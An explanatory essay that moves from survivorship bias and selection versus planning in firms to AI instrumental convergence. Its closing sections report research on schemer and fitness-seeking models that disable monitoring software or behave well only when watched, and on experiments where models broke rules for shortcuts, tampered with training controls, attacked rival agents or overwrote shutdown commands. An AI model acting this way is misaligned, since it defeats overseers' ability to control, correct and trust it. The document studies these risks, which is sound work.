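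Oddly, the table also shows that firms that did badly in the first year do better in the second than average firms. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, used this pattern to separate skill from survivorship. They simulated 600 equally skilled funds over four years and removed the worst tenth each year, which left 393. When they split the survivors into two groups, the better group seemed to stay better. When they used eight groups, the next year's results formed a J, with the worst group doing better than the ones just above it. The results of real funds instead rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, so Hendricks and colleagues concluded that fund performance does persist in the short run.

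*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) estimated that leaving out dead funds raised average performance by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and by 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years. It also found that leaving them out weakened the evidence of persistence, the reverse of the simulated result, presumably because real funds tend to close after several bad years, so leaving them out removes cases of persistently poor performance.

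### How long must success last?

*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) ranked American companies by performance from 1965 to 2008 and compared their records with a random process. In this process, a firm's chance of moving to any other rank next year depends only on its present rank, and the odds are the same for every firm at that rank. High profits can last for a while there, as they might with a patent or a large contract, but no firm is better than another in the long run.

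The number of firms expected to succeed repeatedly by luck depends heavily on the random process assumed. *Lucky or Good?* (2010) describes an earlier version of the research, which examined 865 firms with at least 11 years of data. After adjusting for industry, size and other factors, it found 45 firms that had ranked in the top tenth five or more times. If each year's ranking were independent of the others and each firm had exactly 11 years of data, only two or three firms would do this by luck. But if a firm in the top tenth has an even chance of staying there the next year, about 36 would. The 45 firms are therefore strong evidence of lasting differences under the first assumption but hardly any evidence under the second.

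Henderson and colleagues found more lasting success than their random process would produce, but also enough lucky firms to mislead anyone who picks winners without testing for luck. Raynor and Ahmed (2013), in *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*, went on to identify several hundred exceptional companies and drew rules from them, such as competing on something other than price. A test for luck can't confirm these rules, because it can show that a company's record is unlikely to be chance but not which of the company's habits produced it.

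Early luck can also lead to further success, for example when a popular product gets more shelf space. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that anyone judging a firm's capabilities by its record has to allow for such advantages. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, use a model in which the strength of this effect varies to show that, in extreme cases, the best performers may not be the most able.

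In a simplified version of their argument, firms have abilities from 1 to 10, with equal numbers at each level. Half sell in steady markets, where sales equal ability. The rest sell in fashion-driven markets, where sales are either 20 or 0 regardless of ability. The firms with sales of 20 have an average ability of 5.5, while every firm with sales of 10 has an ability of 10. Sales of 20 therefore show mainly that a firm was in a market where luck counts for more.

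Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 averaged no better than about 40th to 45th with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. Hit songs depend on fashion more than steel or electricity does, so the pattern may be weaker among large corporations.

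### "All great corporations grow and lobby"

Great corporations have grown almost by definition, since nearly all large firms were once small. A reader of corporate histories might go further and conclude that all great corporations also lobby, and that growing and lobbying made them great. But the histories leave out the many small firms that stay open without growing. Growth also doesn't reveal motive. All ten surviving bettors grew eightfold, but they might have bet because they loved risk or were desperate, without caring about size.

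The claim that every great corporation lobbies is false. In the study of the visa cap, 30% of 171 large companies reported no lobbying in six years. Even if every great corporation did lobby, its lobbying could have come after its success. Ford was already one of the world's largest companies when it had three representatives in Washington in the early 1960s.

Failed lobbying is also easy to miss. Adelino and Dinc found that financially weak companies lobbied more. If some of those companies lobbied as a last resort and closed anyway, a list of today's great corporations would leave them out and make lobbying look safer than it was.

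Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose which industries to study. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, point out that researchers tend to study large populations because more data exist on them. Organizational ecologists have found that as the number of firms in an industry grows, entry rates rise and then fall, while exit rates fall and then rise. They attribute this to growing legitimacy followed by competition. Denrell and Kovacs showed that the same pattern appears if the number of firms drifts at random and researchers study only industries that became large.

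### When survivors are good evidence

None of this makes survivors useless as evidence. If survival really depends on a trait, the trait will become more common, and the size of the change shows how much it helped. Let p be the share of firms with the trait at the start and q the share among survivors. If no firm gains or loses the trait, then

survival rate with the trait / survival rate without it = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

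In the closure history, where the share of firms that lobby rose from 30% to 70%, the ratio is 5.4, which matches the survival rates of 93% for firms that lobby and 17% for the rest. The formula would also give 5.4 for the conversion history, but that would be wrong because the survivors there changed their behavior. A researcher therefore needs to know the starting share and whether firms kept the trait.

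Survival can also be a sign of quality. Suppose half of a town's bakeries are well run and have a 10% chance of closing within ten years, while the rest are badly run and have a 50% chance. After ten years, 64% of the surviving bakeries are well run, so assuming that the survivors are no better than the original group would overcorrect for survivorship bias. Stambaugh finds in *Inference about Survivors* that the usual correction for survival is also generally too severe for investments, unless all assets have the same expected return and nobody knew anything about that return beforehand.

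Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found in *When more selection is worse* that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

### What data would settle it

To learn what helps firms survive, researchers need data on a whole cohort, including the firms that closed. They need each firm's entry date, because a record that starts late misses early failures. If a database of the 1,000 firms began after the second bet, it would contain only 20 bettors, each already four times the size of a safe firm, and none of the 60 that had failed. Researchers also need a record of each firm's behavior from before the outcome. Denrell observed that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it doesn't, so interviews with successful founders are a poor substitute for such a record.

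Several of the studies already described meet some of these requirements.

| Study | Includes firms that closed? | Behavior recorded before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| American carmakers, 1885–1981 | Yes, but usually without the reason | Yes, year by year |
| New British businesses | Yes, from the start of each business | Yes, growth to date |
| Chinese television makers, 1993–2003 | Yes, with sales counted separately | Partly, since many firms formed ties during the period |
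| Italian firms with local politicians | Yes | Yes, the election came first |
| American lobbying, 1998–2006 | No | Yes |

The only study in the table that measures registered lobbying is also the only one without closures. To fill this gap, a researcher could take every company listed in 1998, record whether it lobbied, and follow it until it closed, merged or reached the present. Mergers would need separate treatment, because a company may be bought when failing or thriving. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, similarly tracked every investment fund that existed at the end of 1976 and, when one merged, used the merger terms to work out what its investors received.

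## How to tell selected behavior from planned behavior

Even a complete record of which firms lobbied and which closed would not show why each firm lobbied. It would not distinguish a manager who hired lobbyists to save the company from one who renewed a lobbying contract out of habit. Biologists face a similar problem, because animals often do things that help them survive without planning to survive.

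The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers. A fitness-maximizer aims at its own survival or spread and picks whatever serves that aim. An adaptation-executor carries out behavior that led to survival or spread in the past, without aiming at either. If Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what makes people like salt, and how that liking met the body's needs in the conditions where it evolved, rather than how salting her eggs gives her more descendants.

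*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with sugar. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable foods. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they often do harm, but the taste remains. Someone who deliberately tried to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. While sugar was scarce, that person and someone who simply liked sugar would both have eaten it, so we can tell them apart only because conditions changed.

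Yudkowsky points out that a Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the tool. Similarly, the executives who opened a company's lobbying office in 1975 may have had a clear goal, while their successors may just approve its budget each year.

### Seven tests

The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form. Under pure selection, each firm keeps doing what it did before, and only the mix of firms changes. The table omits coercion because a law or a customer's demand usually leaves its own record.

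| Test | Selection | Planning | Imitation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms meet a new situation | They do what they did before | They look for a response that fits | They wait to see what others do | Their responses have no link to the situation |
| A threat is known in advance | Nothing changes until firms start to close | Firms act before it arrives | Firms act after a leading firm does | Changes come at any time |
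| Speed of spread | As fast as firms close or outgrow one another | As fast as managers learn and decide | Slow at first, then faster as examples multiply | No steady direction |
| The usual means is blocked | Firms keep trying it or give up | Firms find another means to the same end | Firms switch after others do | Switches have no link to the obstacle |
| The benefit ends | Firms continue, and the behavior fades as they close | Firms stop once they notice | Firms continue while those they admire do | Firms stop or continue regardless |
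| Managers learn that the behavior pays more or less than they thought | No response | They adjust | They adjust only if others do | No response |
| Written reasons from before the act | None, or reasons unrelated to the benefit | The goal and the expected benefit | The example of other firms | None, or reasons that vary from firm to firm |

Suppose that trucking companies employ lobbyists to keep highway tolls low, and Congress announces that in three years an independent agency will set the tolls by a published formula. Companies that follow an old habit will still be paying their lobbyists in the fourth year. Companies that plan will end the contracts before the agency takes over, or hire engineers to dispute the figures used in the formula. Companies that imitate will wait until the largest trucking company has done one of these things, then do the same.

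Selection and chance look similar at the level of individual firms, because firms don't respond to circumstances in either case. Telling them apart requires comparing how often firms with and without the behavior survive or grow.

### Why no single test is enough

Organizations that plan also have habits. A company that keeps lobbying after its bill has passed may be acting sensibly, because retaining its lobbyists could cost less than finding new ones later. A company that ignores a new situation may plan carefully but not have heard about the change.

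A flexible rule is easy to mistake for foresight. The department store that Cyert and March studied could price an item it had never sold because its pricing rule worked for any cost. Many songbirds put on fat before they migrate, well ahead of the season they are avoiding. Changes in day length help trigger this fattening, and researchers can set it off indoors by adjusting the lights.

The experiment with lights suggests improving the test by separating the warning sign from the danger. A company that hires lobbyists whenever newspapers report a hostile bill will do so even when the bill has no chance of passing, and it will miss a damaging budget clause that no newspaper mentions. A planner should do better in both cases.

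People often invent reasons for an act afterwards, so written reasons are less direct evidence than they seem. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. This is why the table specifies reasons from before the act. Even these can mislead, since a lobbyist who wants a larger budget will write a memo full of expected benefits, and the chief executive may approve it for some other reason.

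Several tests together are more convincing than one. Suppose planning and selection seem equally likely at first, and one result is twice as likely under planning as under selection. The odds become 2 to 1 in favor of planning, and four such results make them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But this calculation assumes that the results are independent. If a single flexible rule could have produced all four, they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

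### Elster's requirement

Some explanations skip these tests and rely on benefits alone, such as the claim that large companies lobby because lobbying is good for large companies. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to explanations of this kind in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). A benefit comes after the behavior that produces it, so it can explain the behavior only if something carries its effect back. Elster set out five conditions for explaining a behavior by its benefit to a group:

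1. The behavior produces the benefit.
2. The benefit is good for the group.
3. The people who carry out the behavior do not intend the benefit.
4. The group does not recognize the benefit, or does not know that the behavior causes it.
5. The benefit keeps the behavior going through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

If managers lobby to win a tariff, the third condition, that the effect be unintended, fails, and planning explains the lobbying. If they lobby out of habit, a selection explanation still requires evidence of a feedback loop that sustains the habit. For example, the tariff might raise the firm's profits and let it outgrow its rivals while it keeps lobbying. Elster accepted explanations based on competition between firms because competition can supply such a loop.

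Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, replied that we can have good evidence that a benefit explains something before we know how it does so. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen is right that an explanation can be true even if nobody has found the mechanism. But his reply doesn't help much with lobbying, because planning and selection would both produce a link between lobbying and its benefits, so the link alone can't show which of them produced it.

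### Can corporations evolve?

A feedback loop can build up changes over many generations only if firms pass on their traits. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that corporations do this too poorly to evolve as organisms do. He agrees that they compete, sometimes die and occasionally have offspring, such as a division that becomes a separate company. But these offspring resemble their parents only loosely, partly because much of a company's character comes from its top managers, who cannot be duplicated. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation.

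A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in every generation competition raises the survivors' average on some trait by one point, and that offspring keep a fraction r of their parents' lead over the original average. The accumulated gain then levels off at

r / (1 − r) points

The gain never exceeds about 2.3 points if r is 0.7, no matter how long competition continues, but it can reach 999 if r is 0.999.

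Corporations have also had little time to evolve by selection. Yudkowsky says a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and thinks corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution even if they copied themselves perfectly. If a generation of firms lasts 20 years, 768 generations would take more than 15,000 years.

Yudkowsky measures the contributions of selection and planning in bits, where each bit of information halves the number of possibilities. When 60 firms in a 100-firm industry close, selection supplies at most log₂(100/40), or about 1.3 bits. A complex feature of a corporation may take hundreds of bits to specify. Yudkowsky concludes that human intelligence supplies nearly all of them, and that bankruptcy adds a few by removing some bad designs. Similarly, we are more likely to see long-lived stars, but new stars don't inherit the accident that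 made an old one last.

His argument applies to complex features. Whether a firm lobbies at all is a yes-or-no trait, which takes only one bit of information to specify. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that a single step of selection among self-copying machines could have dramatic results if one machine lost the part that stops it from copying itself. Selection could therefore make lobbying common within a few decades. But it could not have produced the Chamber of Commerce's system of alerts, local committees and regional offices in that time, so people must have worked that out.

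Critics can reply that some businesses copy themselves very accurately. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* reports that the chipmaker Intel uses the same paint on the walls of all its chip plants, under the motto "copy exactly". Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, linked inaccurate copying to failure among the outlets of a franchise organization, which suggests that competition can punish a bad copy. Not every chain works this way, however. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009), a blog post by a co-author of the IKEA expert Anna Jonsson, argues that IKEA did not perfect a model and then freeze it before expanding. (The "Arrow core" is the knowledge a company needs to reproduce its business elsewhere.)

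Each outlet of a franchise copies the template from headquarters, not from another outlet, so a chain with 10,000 outlets may be only one generation deep, however accurate the copying. If one outlet finds a better method, the method spreads through the template only when headquarters decides to adopt it, which is planning.

Spin-offs are a better reply to Yudkowsky's argument. The economist Steven Klepper found that American car companies founded by former employees of the leading carmakers did better than most other new ones. Damon Phillips found in a 2002 study of Silicon Valley law firms that new firms were more likely to survive if they had received people and practices from an established firm. Something valuable evidently passes from the parent firm to the new one, though it may be the founders' talent rather than the parent's way of working. These studies show inheritance over a generation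 or so, while Yudkowsky's argument is about how much remains after many generations.

Business ideas can spread without companies having offspring, because one company can copy another's directly. One commenter on the post cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who treats the business plan as the thing that competes and spreads. Another pointed out that companies pass on documents and computer programs, which can be copied as exactly as DNA. However, people choose which business plan to copy and usually alter it. This kind of evolution depends on managers' judgment at every step, so most of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds.

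### When competition favors planners

Selection and planning can also work together. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how evolution at first gave animals fixed responses, such as growing toward light. It later gave them drives such as hunger, and the animals worked out how to satisfy those drives. For example, the essayist's hunger came from evolution, but the essayist worked out that opening the fridge for a slice of cheese would satisfy it.

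Competition might similarly favor firms that have a planning department without shaping any particular plan. Suppose 20 of an industry's 100 firms plan and 80 follow fixed rules. In a decade when conditions change sharply, 80% of the planners survive, compared with only 40% of the others. In a decade when conditions are stable, planning is a needless expense, so 85% of the planners survive, compared with 90% of the others.

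| Four decades | Planners left | Rule-followers left | Planners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with sharp changes, two quiet | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| All quiet | 10 | 52 | 17% |

In the first case, selection explains why planners make up nearly half of the industry, and planning explains what each of them does. Researchers would therefore get different answers depending on whether they asked why a firm lobbies or why firms that lobby are so common. The second case shows that competition doesn't always favor planners.

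Firms that plan may also have goals that differ from the ones competition rewards. Tooby and Cosmides thought that people evolved to pursue more immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting a child, rather than fitness itself. A sales target is a comparable goal for a manager. Pursuing it may have kept firms alive in the past, and a manager can still pursue it ingeniously after it has stopped doing so.

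Managers also act as selectors, because they decide which projects get money and which employees get promoted. Robert Burgelman's research on Intel describes a case where nobody planned the result. Intel had a rule that gave factory capacity to the products that earned the most per silicon wafer. In the early 1980s, the rule shifted production from memory chips to microprocessors, while top managers still thought of Intel as a memory company. By the time they decided in 1985 to leave the memory business, most of the shift had already happened. Managers had chosen the rule deliberately, but the change in direction came from applying it, so a written plan for that change would have appeared only late in the process.

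### Growth and lobbying

The evidence on lobbying and growth from earlier studies fits into the seven tests as follows.

| Test | Lobbying | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| New situation | When the visa limit fell, companies with lobbyists took up the issue, and almost none of the others did | Oil companies kept expanding when they had more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling |
| Threat known in advance | Lobbying on visas rose when the limit fell, though Congress had set the date years before | Some founders plan for growth before they ask investors for money |
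| Speed of spread | The number of Washington offices rose by over 400 in ten years | Little evidence on how fast the habit of reinvesting spreads |
| Usual means blocked | Companies could not give their own money to federal candidates, so many set up political action committees | Some oil companies bought businesses in other industries |
| Benefit ends | Many companies kept their lobbyists after business had won its main fights | Steelmakers cut jobs heavily in the early 1980s |
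| New information | Little direct evidence | Ford dropped a smaller car after learning that it would save only $36 |
| Written reasons | The National Association of Manufacturers explained its move to Washington in 1972 | About a quarter of people starting a business wanted it to grow as large as possible |

The speed at which lobbying spread and the written reasons for it suggest that companies planned it at first, but habit explains why they continued about as well as planning does. Corporate political action committees look like a planned response to an obstacle, but labor unions had used such committees since the 1940s, so companies may have copied the unions.

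The visa case shows signs of both planning and selection. The companies with lobbyists responded as planners would, while almost all of the others did nothing, as we would expect under selection if they never had the habit of lobbying. But managers who do plan might also have overlooked the issue.

Growth is harder to judge because firms can grow without any manager pursuing it. The oil executives pursued it flexibly, which fits planning. But they may have been like people with a taste for sugar, who find resourceful ways to get it even when it does them no good.

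That comparison doesn't show whether the preference for growth comes from selection among firms or from pay that rises with firm size. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing executives whose pay depends on firm size with similar executives whose pay does not. If the second group expanded their firms just as eagerly, pay could not be the main reason.

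## What the corporate record implies for AI systems

Steelmakers, publishers and breweries have different aims, yet they accumulate resources, try to survive and, once large, often seek political influence. Someone might infer that capable AI systems will do the same, whatever goals their developers give them.

AI researchers reached this conclusion without mentioning firms. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, because those means serve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the shared means he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better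 thinking, better technology and more resources. Corporations would be useful evidence for the thesis because they have existed for centuries, while capable AI agents have existed for only a few years.

### Useful means and chosen means

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: goal realization, that certain means would help an agent achieve most goals, and goal pursuit, that most intelligent agents would pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that AI threatens humanity's existence would require showing that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently.

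Companies also don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Nearly every listed American company would benefit from influence over tax law, but most never lobbied, and most people about to start a business wanted to keep it small. The record therefore supports goal realization better than goal pursuit. It is weak evidence about permanent disempowerment, because companies usually want to get favorable laws from a government, not to replace it.

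Thorstad also notes that theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about an AI system's designers. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that, under such minimal assumptions, only a few means are convergent: keeping options open, keeping present goals and leaving less to chance. A cautious bakery can keep its options open by retaining its earnings, even if it has no wish to expand.

Alexander Turner, who proved one of the best-known of these theorems with colleagues, argued in January 2026 that convergence depends on how an agent selects its plans. He was responding to the view that the danger lies in the set of possible plans, because most plans that achieve something very difficult would also harm people. Suppose a steelmaker can try to win a contract with a bribe, which works 90% of the time, or with a better bid, which works 70% of the time. A manager who picks the option most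 likely to succeed will pay the bribe, while one who refuses to break the law will accept the lower odds. The 20-point difference is an example of the alignment tax, the success that an agent gives up by acting safely. The agent's way of selecting plans determines whether it accepts that loss, but the size of the loss depends on the world.

One reader replied that an agent's character may matter little if nearly all the plans that work are dangerous. Similarly, someone who closes an opening between two containers of gas will trap about half the particles on each side, however they move their hand, because almost every arrangement of the particles is split about evenly. Turner allows that training a system hard for success might by default produce one that picks dangerous plans, but corporate history can't confirm this because it is a claim about training.

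### What the record shows under each explanation

If the convergence came from managers' planning, it is direct evidence about reasoners with goals. Lobbying in the 1970s is a fair example, because a steelmaker and a food company wanted different things but both decided they needed influence in Washington. Growth is a worse example. If executives expand their firms for higher pay, the firms converge because the executives share a final goal. Instrumental convergence concerns agents whose final goals differ, so human managers, who mostly like money and prestige, are a poor test of it.

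If selection made corporations behave alike, their record is evidence about populations under competition. In the models where firms that reinvest end up with nearly all the capital, nobody has to want growth. Similarly, if many AI systems compete and keep their traits, those that attract users, money and computing power will become common. This wouldn't imply that a single system with no rivals would try to acquire anything.

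Corporate behavior that comes from imitation or chance is weak evidence for either claim. A company that opens a Washington office because its rivals have one reveals little about what a reasoner would work out independently, and a firm that became large by luck may never have aimed to. But AI systems can imitate too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and even other companies' models take on the character after a few lines of prompting. An AI system that resists shutdown might likewise be imitating stories in its training data.

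### Competition without a scheming agent

Some writers think competition could lead to disaster even if no AI system plans it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which software takes over managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so the rest automate more of their decisions. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch tells two other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks automate instead of falling behind, and both end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. He argues that correcting one company or one AI system would not be enough, and that competitive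 pressure should be reduced too.

A critic asked why a company would stop benefiting its shareholders if its AI systems served them faithfully. Such a company could invest as heavily as its rivals and still let shareholders decide how to use the proceeds. Critch answered that boards would give up their regular checks on an automated chief executive because the checks slow the company down, though each board would wish the others would stop doing so. His story requires strong pressure on companies that lag, and in most industries that pressure is weak. Automation could change this if it cut costs as much as chain stores did in retailing.

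Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems themselves will meet the usual conditions for selection: variation, retention and differences in how fast they spread. He expects selection to favor selfish behavior, meaning behavior that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break the law, so it should perform better.

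Selection will occur under these conditions, but they don't determine which traits it will favor. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that would help a system spread. A system would spread more slowly if its lawbreaking led to lawsuits and lost customers for its owner, so the outcome depends on how often people catch the lawbreaking.

Kulveit and colleagues rely less on what AI systems are like. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP goes to labor and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did the work, people would lose both their wages and the influence that comes from being needed. Even if no AI system sought power, institutions that resisted replacing people would lose out to those that didn't,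 and companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy in favor of replacement.

The corporate record supports the claim about political influence better than the claim that those who resist will disappear. Large companies routinely lobby for favorable rules, but inefficient firms often last for years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

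### Training as selection

Selection also occurs while developers train a single system. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the system attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to work out which motivations would lead a system to behave in ways that training preserves.

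They describe three main families. A fitness-seeker aims at a high score, or at whatever else leads training to keep it. A schemer has some other long-term goal and does well in training so that people will deploy it. A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to score well. In the terms used for firms and organisms, the kludge is an adaptation-executor and the fitness-seeker is close to a fitness-maximizer. Only the schemer fully fits the instrumental convergence thesis, because it wants influence as a means to something else.

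Suppose that training rewards a system for making a program pass its tests, and that one of the tests is faulty.

| Motivation | In training | In deployment, if it could switch off the software that monitors it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Writes code that satisfies the faulty test | Does so if this would raise its score |
| Schemer | Writes code that satisfies the faulty test | Does so if it expects to get away with it and gain power |
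| Kludge | Writes code that satisfies the faulty test | Probably leaves it alone, because its habits don't cover the case |

The scores can't show which of the three motivations a model has, just as a count of firms that lobby can't show whether they do so by plan or by habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that simplicity may favor some motivations over others. A schemer has to work out that good scores serve its long-term goal, and training may gradually remove reasoning that doesn't improve the score. This would make fitness-seekers more likely than schemers.

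Developers could look for fitness-seekers with what Mallen calls an honest test, truthfully offering a system control over its own training in a sealed environment and seeing whether it sets its score to the maximum. A system that cares only about its current score should accept, if it believes the offer. One that wants to remain in use might refuse, because accepting could lead developers to discard it. Training against every system that accepts might therefore leave developers with the ones that are harder to detect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misalignment in current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

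Mallen has since written that the model leaves out reflection, in which a system thinks about its motivations and may change them, and that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He also expects these motivations to change during use, once systems remember more and communicate with one another, much as culture has shaped what people want. If he is right, even a perfect account of training would not be enough to predict how a system behaves later.

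### Experiments on AI models

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether AI models break rules when doing so is useful. The study gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a cloud service was short of money, and the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could tamper with the controls that were about to end a training run. The prompts did not suggest the shortcuts. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

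The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. How often the models took it depended heavily on the conditions.

| Change in the conditions | Change in how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure can't succeed | +15.7 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
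| The rules are vague | +4.8 points |
| The prompt calls the task critical | 0.0 points |
| The prompt also describes the stakes as existential | −0.5 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it no longer helps | −7.6 points, compared with a permitted shortcut that helps |

Models took the shortcut less often once it stopped helping, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful. In 74 of the 83 cases confirmed by transcript review, they had tried the approved procedure first. This resembles the search for a nearby remedy that Cyert and March described.

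The experiment is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the shortcuts served the task the model had been given and several had nothing to do with its own survival or resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they recorded what models did, not why. The tasks were short, and although only 11 transcripts clearly expressed suspicion of a test, models may have suspected one in other runs without mentioning it. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

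*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulated world where the energy they needed to survive was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The four other models never attacked. The reported averages and spreads imply six trials per condition, so attacks fell from five to one. Six trials are too few to measure a rate precisely, and a tendency that depends so much on one word in the prompt doesn't look like a stable goal of survival.

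In another widely discussed test, experimenters interrupted models that were solving mathematics problems and told them to shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis attributed much of this resistance to ambiguous instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems.

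Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real use. The review included studies partly for their influence, so it probably favors striking results, a bias similar to that of studying only successful firms. It also covers models only up to mid-2025, so it can't rule out stronger tendencies in newer ones.

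### Where firms and AI systems differ

The people in a firm limit what it will do. Employees refuse orders, leak documents and quit, and managers usually have some moral scruples. An AI system without such scruples would be more dangerous than the corporate record suggests, while one with stronger scruples, if developers could train it to have them, would be less dangerous.

Developers can also copy an AI system exactly. Selection among firms soon levels off because new firms inherit so little from old ones, but exact copies lose nothing, so small advantages could accumulate over many generations. Exact copying also removes the variation that selection depends on, and if the original system has a dangerous motivation, every copy has it too.

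AI generations can also be much shorter. With a new version every week, Yudkowsky's 768 generations would pass in less than 15 years, and Hendrycks imagines systems that modify themselves hundreds of times an hour.

Developers control selection among AI systems more closely than anyone controls selection among firms in a market. A developer who keeps the best of 1,000 versions of a system applies about 10 bits of selection in one step, compared with at most 1.3 bits when 60 of 100 firms close. The developer also decides what counts as best, and so can select against power-seeking, which competition among firms may reward. But developers can only select on behavior they observe, and a scheming system would behave well while they were watching.

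Most AI developers are companies that compete with one another, so the evidence about firms applies to them directly. According to Redwood Research, a developer that finds signs of misalignment in a new system can deploy it anyway, train against the signs and risk hiding the problem, or fall behind its rivals. An established, profitable company can usually afford to fall behind for a while, but a developer that spends more than it earns and depends on investors who expect growth may not be able to.
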